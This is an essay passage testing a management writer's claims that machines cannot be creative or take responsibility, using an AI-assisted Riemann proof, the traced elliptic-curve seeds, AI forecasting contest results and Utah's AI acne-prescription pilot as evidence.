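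After that, according to Alpöge, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). The pair had begun to look at replacing Stepanov's repeated zeros with chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, Claude proposed a chain of about √*X* links, or about a thousand links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

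The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, writes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. He compares it to the computer Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov at chess by searching further through the possible moves than a person could. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, lists tools from several established parts of number theory. The proof therefore looks more like Tao's new connection, or Boden's combinational creativity on an enormous scale. Alpöge chose where to look for the connection, so he has a better claim than Claude to having changed the box, though the bold idea of using such a long chain was Claude's.

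Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", a move AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 that experts first took for a mistake. The move followed the rules of Go but changed how people saw the game. De Brabandere would have to say whether a machine's move still counts as creative if only people see the game differently because of it.

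For now, he could answer that the Riemann proof has changed very little about how anyone sees the primes. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof has to give people insight, and that AI proofs have not. This is a fair point about understanding, but the situation is changing quickly. Within five days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein, also with the help of AI, has drafted a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory, although thirteen of the necessary steps are still unproved. If work like this changes how mathematicians see the primes, a machine will have contributed to that change.

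### The elliptic-curve seeds

A smaller discovery, from October 2026, tests Larson's argument and de Brabandere's more directly. Widely used American standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, which secures digital messages and signatures, rely on curves generated from "seed" numbers. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining them, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to give itself a secret way in. An NSA employee remembered that the seeds came from a joke phrase, so people tried to find it.

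They were looking for the wrong kind of thing. Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal Claude model had taken under half an hour to trace the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

People who believe that a seed is a disguised phrase will try more phrases, much as managers who believe that Bic is a pen company will think of more pens. Trying more phrases would never have led them to the clock. Someone had to abandon the working assumption, and Anthropic credits the model with finding the answer. The model's explanation was also an abduction, and people who had spent years on the puzzle had not found it.

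De Brabandere could object that a random number generator is a familiar idea, and that the model had no attachment to the joke phrase. But if a lack of attachment makes it easier to leave a box, machines may have an advantage at the thing he says they cannot do. A stronger objection would be that the joke phrase was a belief about the facts, which a calculation could refute. "We make pens" was true, and no calculation could have shown that Bic should prefer "we make disposable objects". In the seeds example, a machine replaced a false hypothesis, which is easier to recognize as progress than replacing one true description with a more useful one.

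His remark that computers won't tell us what to look for also holds in both cases. Bernhard Riemann posed his problem 167 years before Claude helped solve it, and Valsorda had already offered a reward for the answer about the seeds.

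## Doubt, judgement and responsibility

De Brabandere's second limit on AI is responsibility, which he and Haanaes call a philosophical limit. He begins with a preference, saying "I don't want to assign a machine some responsibilities." His example is a chief executive who commits to a new strategy, knowing that nobody can guarantee it. He says this takes "a form of judgment that no algorithm can replicate", and that the strategy "becomes good when you, as a human being, decide" that it is and say "I take the risk."

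He runs together three claims that need different kinds of support:

- **A machine cannot judge under uncertainty.** This concerns ability, so tests can count against it.
- **A machine cannot bear responsibility.** This depends on what being responsible requires. Peter Lang's summary of his latest book puts it bluntly: "A machine can't be creative or responsible."
- **People should not hand responsibility to a machine.** This concerns what people ought to do, and no test of the machine's ability can settle it.

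People could be right to keep the decision even if machines came to judge better than they do. Consulting, de Brabandere's own profession, offers a comparison. A consultant from BCG may be better at strategy than the client's chief executive, but the consultant only recommends. The chief executive decides, because the company's board appointed her and can dismiss her. The same reason would apply if a machine gave better advice than BCG.

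His remark that a strategy "becomes good" when a person decides on it can't be literally true. Blockbuster's managers decided to rent videos by post, and the company went bankrupt anyway. A weaker version is more plausible. Many strategies work only if the staff put effort into them, and people may work harder for someone who has staked her job on the plan. That would give human decision-makers an advantage over machines, but it depends on how employees feel about machines, which could change.

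### Doubt

De Brabandere thinks no strategy comes with a guarantee because people have only simplifications to think with. "Everything here is a hypothesis," he says of what is in our minds. That is why doubt is the first of his five steps towards a new box. It is also central to what he calls critical thinking. Giammona quotes him and Iny calling doubt "the crucial first step toward creativity and liberation". In an exercise in the BCG booklet, readers ask themselves when they last questioned each of their boxes and imagine each box's opposite.

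A language model can say how sure it is of an answer, and researchers can check whether these statements are any good. One common measure is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event a probability *p*, the score is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose the true chance is 70%. A forecaster who says 70% will score 0.21 on average. One who claims to be certain will average 0.30, and one who shrugs and says 50% will always score 0.25. The measure therefore rewards forecasters who admit exactly as much uncertainty as they should.

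In October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the language model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 on a leaderboard where lower scores are better and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, scored 0.081. By July 2026 the best models had probably caught up, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A good score requires both knowing about the world and recognising what one doesn't know, so these results don't measure the second ability separately. But a model that was often certain and wrong could not have done so well, since each such mistake carries a penalty of a full point.

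A machine that reports its uncertainty accurately shows how likely its answers are to be right, but de Brabandere wants people to doubt their questions. In 1972 a perfect forecaster would have given a probability of 100% to the statement "Bic makes pens", and would have been right but no closer to thinking of a lighter. De Brabandere wants managers to doubt whether "pens" is the most useful way to describe the business. A probability can't express that doubt, because it measures only whether the description is true.

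A language model can also question a question if someone asks it to, and a company could ask it every month. The model may not feel the discomfort of doubt, though. When Iny discussed the book in an interview for Chicago Booth, a business school, one question was how people get over "the unsettling nature of doubt". If doubt has to be unsettling, a machine that feels nothing cannot doubt. But the book's method helps people overcome this discomfort, so a machine that doesn't feel it could still go through the method's first step.

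### Judging the odds

An algorithm can easily commit to something without a guarantee. Suppose a new strategy has a 60% chance of earning €100 million and a 40% chance of losing €50 million, while the old one will certainly earn €20 million. The new strategy is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = €40 million on average, so a program that maximizes expected profit will choose it. But somebody has to judge that the chance of success is 60%, because a new strategy has no track record from which to calculate it.

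Forecasting contests test this kind of judgement. The platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of its ten best bots with ten professional forecasters on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero is a draw and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Was the professionals' lead statistically significant? |
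|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the latest one more than nine times in ten. That doesn't prove they are equal, and the best people still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. The choice of bots for the team also matters, because a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

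In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says they are now close, though he also works with a company that makes AI forecasters. When he wrote in August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first, in competition with people.

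The claim that no algorithm can replicate judgement under uncertainty is therefore false for a large class of questions. De Brabandere could point out that a chief executive does more than forecast. She decides which strategies to consider, her own actions affect whether they succeed, and she may wait years to find out. The contests test none of this, but they do cover the part of her job that he stresses, which is acting when nobody can be sure of the result. Most of what they leave out is the choice of what the company should aim for, and the best reason to leave that choice to her is that it's her job, whether or not a machine could do it.

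### The novelist's title

De Brabandere's other example is a novelist who asks ChatGPT for titles and then makes the final choice herself. He says that "the last mile is to give up rationality."

Suppose ChatGPT gives her fifty titles. She can reject most of them for good reasons, because one gives away the ending, another belongs to a famous book and several are dull. Perhaps three are left, each with something in its favour. She has no argument that decides between them, so she chooses the one she likes. People plausibly choose both titles and houses this way.

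But giving up rationality can't be what makes her choice human, because a program could reject the same forty-seven titles and pick one of the last three at random, which would be even less rational. Her choice matters because it is her novel and her name will be on the cover. If readers hate the title, she can't blame ChatGPT. The example shows why she should make the decision, but not that a machine would have chosen worse.

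It also fits badly with de Brabandere's 2009 essay for BCG, which compares the brain to a two-stroke engine whose imagining stroke matters more than its selecting one. ChatGPT now does the suggesting and the writer does the selecting, so by his earlier standard the machine has the more important job. The 2013 booklet adds to the conflict, because it describes most people as better at converging on an idea than at producing many, which means the machine is supplying what they find harder.

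De Brabandere could fairly reply that all fifty titles lie inside a box the writer set when she wrote the book and asked for a title. The executives at De Castellane also thought of products easily once they had their new box, so on this view ChatGPT does only the easy part.

The reply works for this request, but the writer could ask for something else. She might think she has written a war novel and ask ChatGPT what else it could be about. If it answers that the book is really about two brothers who can't forgive each other, and she agrees, she has a new box and will want different titles. The reply also has a drawback. If ChatGPT's list isn't creative because it was written inside an existing box, the writer's choice from it isn't creative either, because she chooses inside the same box.

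A simpler explanation is that the hard part of the work has changed. In 2009 a company had to run a workshop to get fifty ideas, so producing them seemed to matter most. Now that anyone can get fifty in a few seconds, choosing well takes more of the effort. If so, de Brabandere is right to put more weight on selecting than he used to, but he should give up the view that imagining is always the decisive step.

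### Who answers for a prescription

In October 2026 Nolla Health, a company in Utah, announced a pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatment. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. After 10 to 15 minutes they get a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The role of physicians shrinks in three stages.

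| Stage | Who issues the prescription | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients, at least four weeks | The AI drafts it and two physicians must independently approve it | Every prescription, before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 patients, at least eight weeks | The AI | Every case, afterwards |
| Later patients | The AI | A 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or a side effect |

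To move to the next stage, Nolla has to meet safety targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. It also needs written approval from the state.

Legal responsibility does not pass to the machine along with the decisions. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and Nolla's parent company, the company is "fully responsible" for monitoring and running the service. Its terms of use may not limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. The state has relaxed some of its rules for twelve months but does not endorse the product. By the second stage in Utah, a machine makes the judgement while a company takes the risk, two roles that de Brabandere's chief executive combines.

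The arrangement partly supports de Brabandere's claim that a machine cannot bear responsibility, since nobody proposed to make the AI liable. But Nolla isn't human either, and the law can hold it responsible because it has money to pay damages and managers who want to avoid paying them. An AI system has neither, and although legislators could require one to carry its own insurance to compensate patients, suing the software would not make anyone more careful. Moral responsibility may require more, such as the ability to regret a mistake. De Brabandere says computers lack this ability, and a company has it only through the people in it.

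The harder question is whether people should delegate in this way. In the third stage, no physician will see most of the routine prescriptions. A patient harmed by one of these prescriptions could seek damages from Nolla, but no person would have decided on her treatment. Utah's medical board had raised a similar worry about an earlier pilot by another company, Doctronic, in which an AI renews prescriptions. In its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce describes the board's concern that the system would authorize refills independently, and promises to involve the board more in future.

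Insisting on a physician also has drawbacks for patients, who have to wait for an appointment and pay for it, while Nolla offers its service from $4.99 a month. Nolla has an obvious interest in making this comparison, but if the AI proves as safe as physicians, some patients will be worse off for having to see one. De Brabandere speaks only of "some responsibilities", so he might not object to an AI prescribing acne cream.

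His position is more convincing when applied to the chief executive. People disagree about what a company is for, and better forecasts from a machine couldn't settle that, whereas everyone agrees on what an acne treatment is for and physicians can check whether it works. De Brabandere and colleagues advise leaders to choose their next strategic vision themselves before competitors or regulators impose one. A chief executive who accepts whatever a machine recommends will still have to answer for the result but will have trouble explaining why she wanted it.

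### Thinking more and forecasting less

De Brabandere advises people using AI to let it produce many ideas, but to choose among them themselves and to think more than before. According to Peter Lang's summary, more machines will mean more thinking for people because machines can be neither creative nor responsible. The advice would hold even if machines could be creative, because someone who has to answer for a decision needs to understand it, and a hundred good proposals give her more to understand than three bad ones. But it depends on people keeping the responsibility. When they also hand over the decision, as in the later stages of the Utah pilot, they can think less, and part of the purpose is to save that effort.

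The Metaculus results support his other advice, to forecast less and prepare more. A manager who looked at the scores in mid-2025 would have seen the bots falling further behind, but within a year they had almost caught up. Preparing still requires some forecasting, because nobody can prepare for everything. But a company could, for example, decide now what it would do if AI took over half its work within two years, and what it would do if progress stalled, without having to predict which will happen.

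De Brabandere says his role is to clarify. He recalls spending a day with a chief executive who was paralysed by competing AI priorities. By the end they had solved nothing, but the executive was happy and said, "We are still nowhere, but now I know where I'm going to start."
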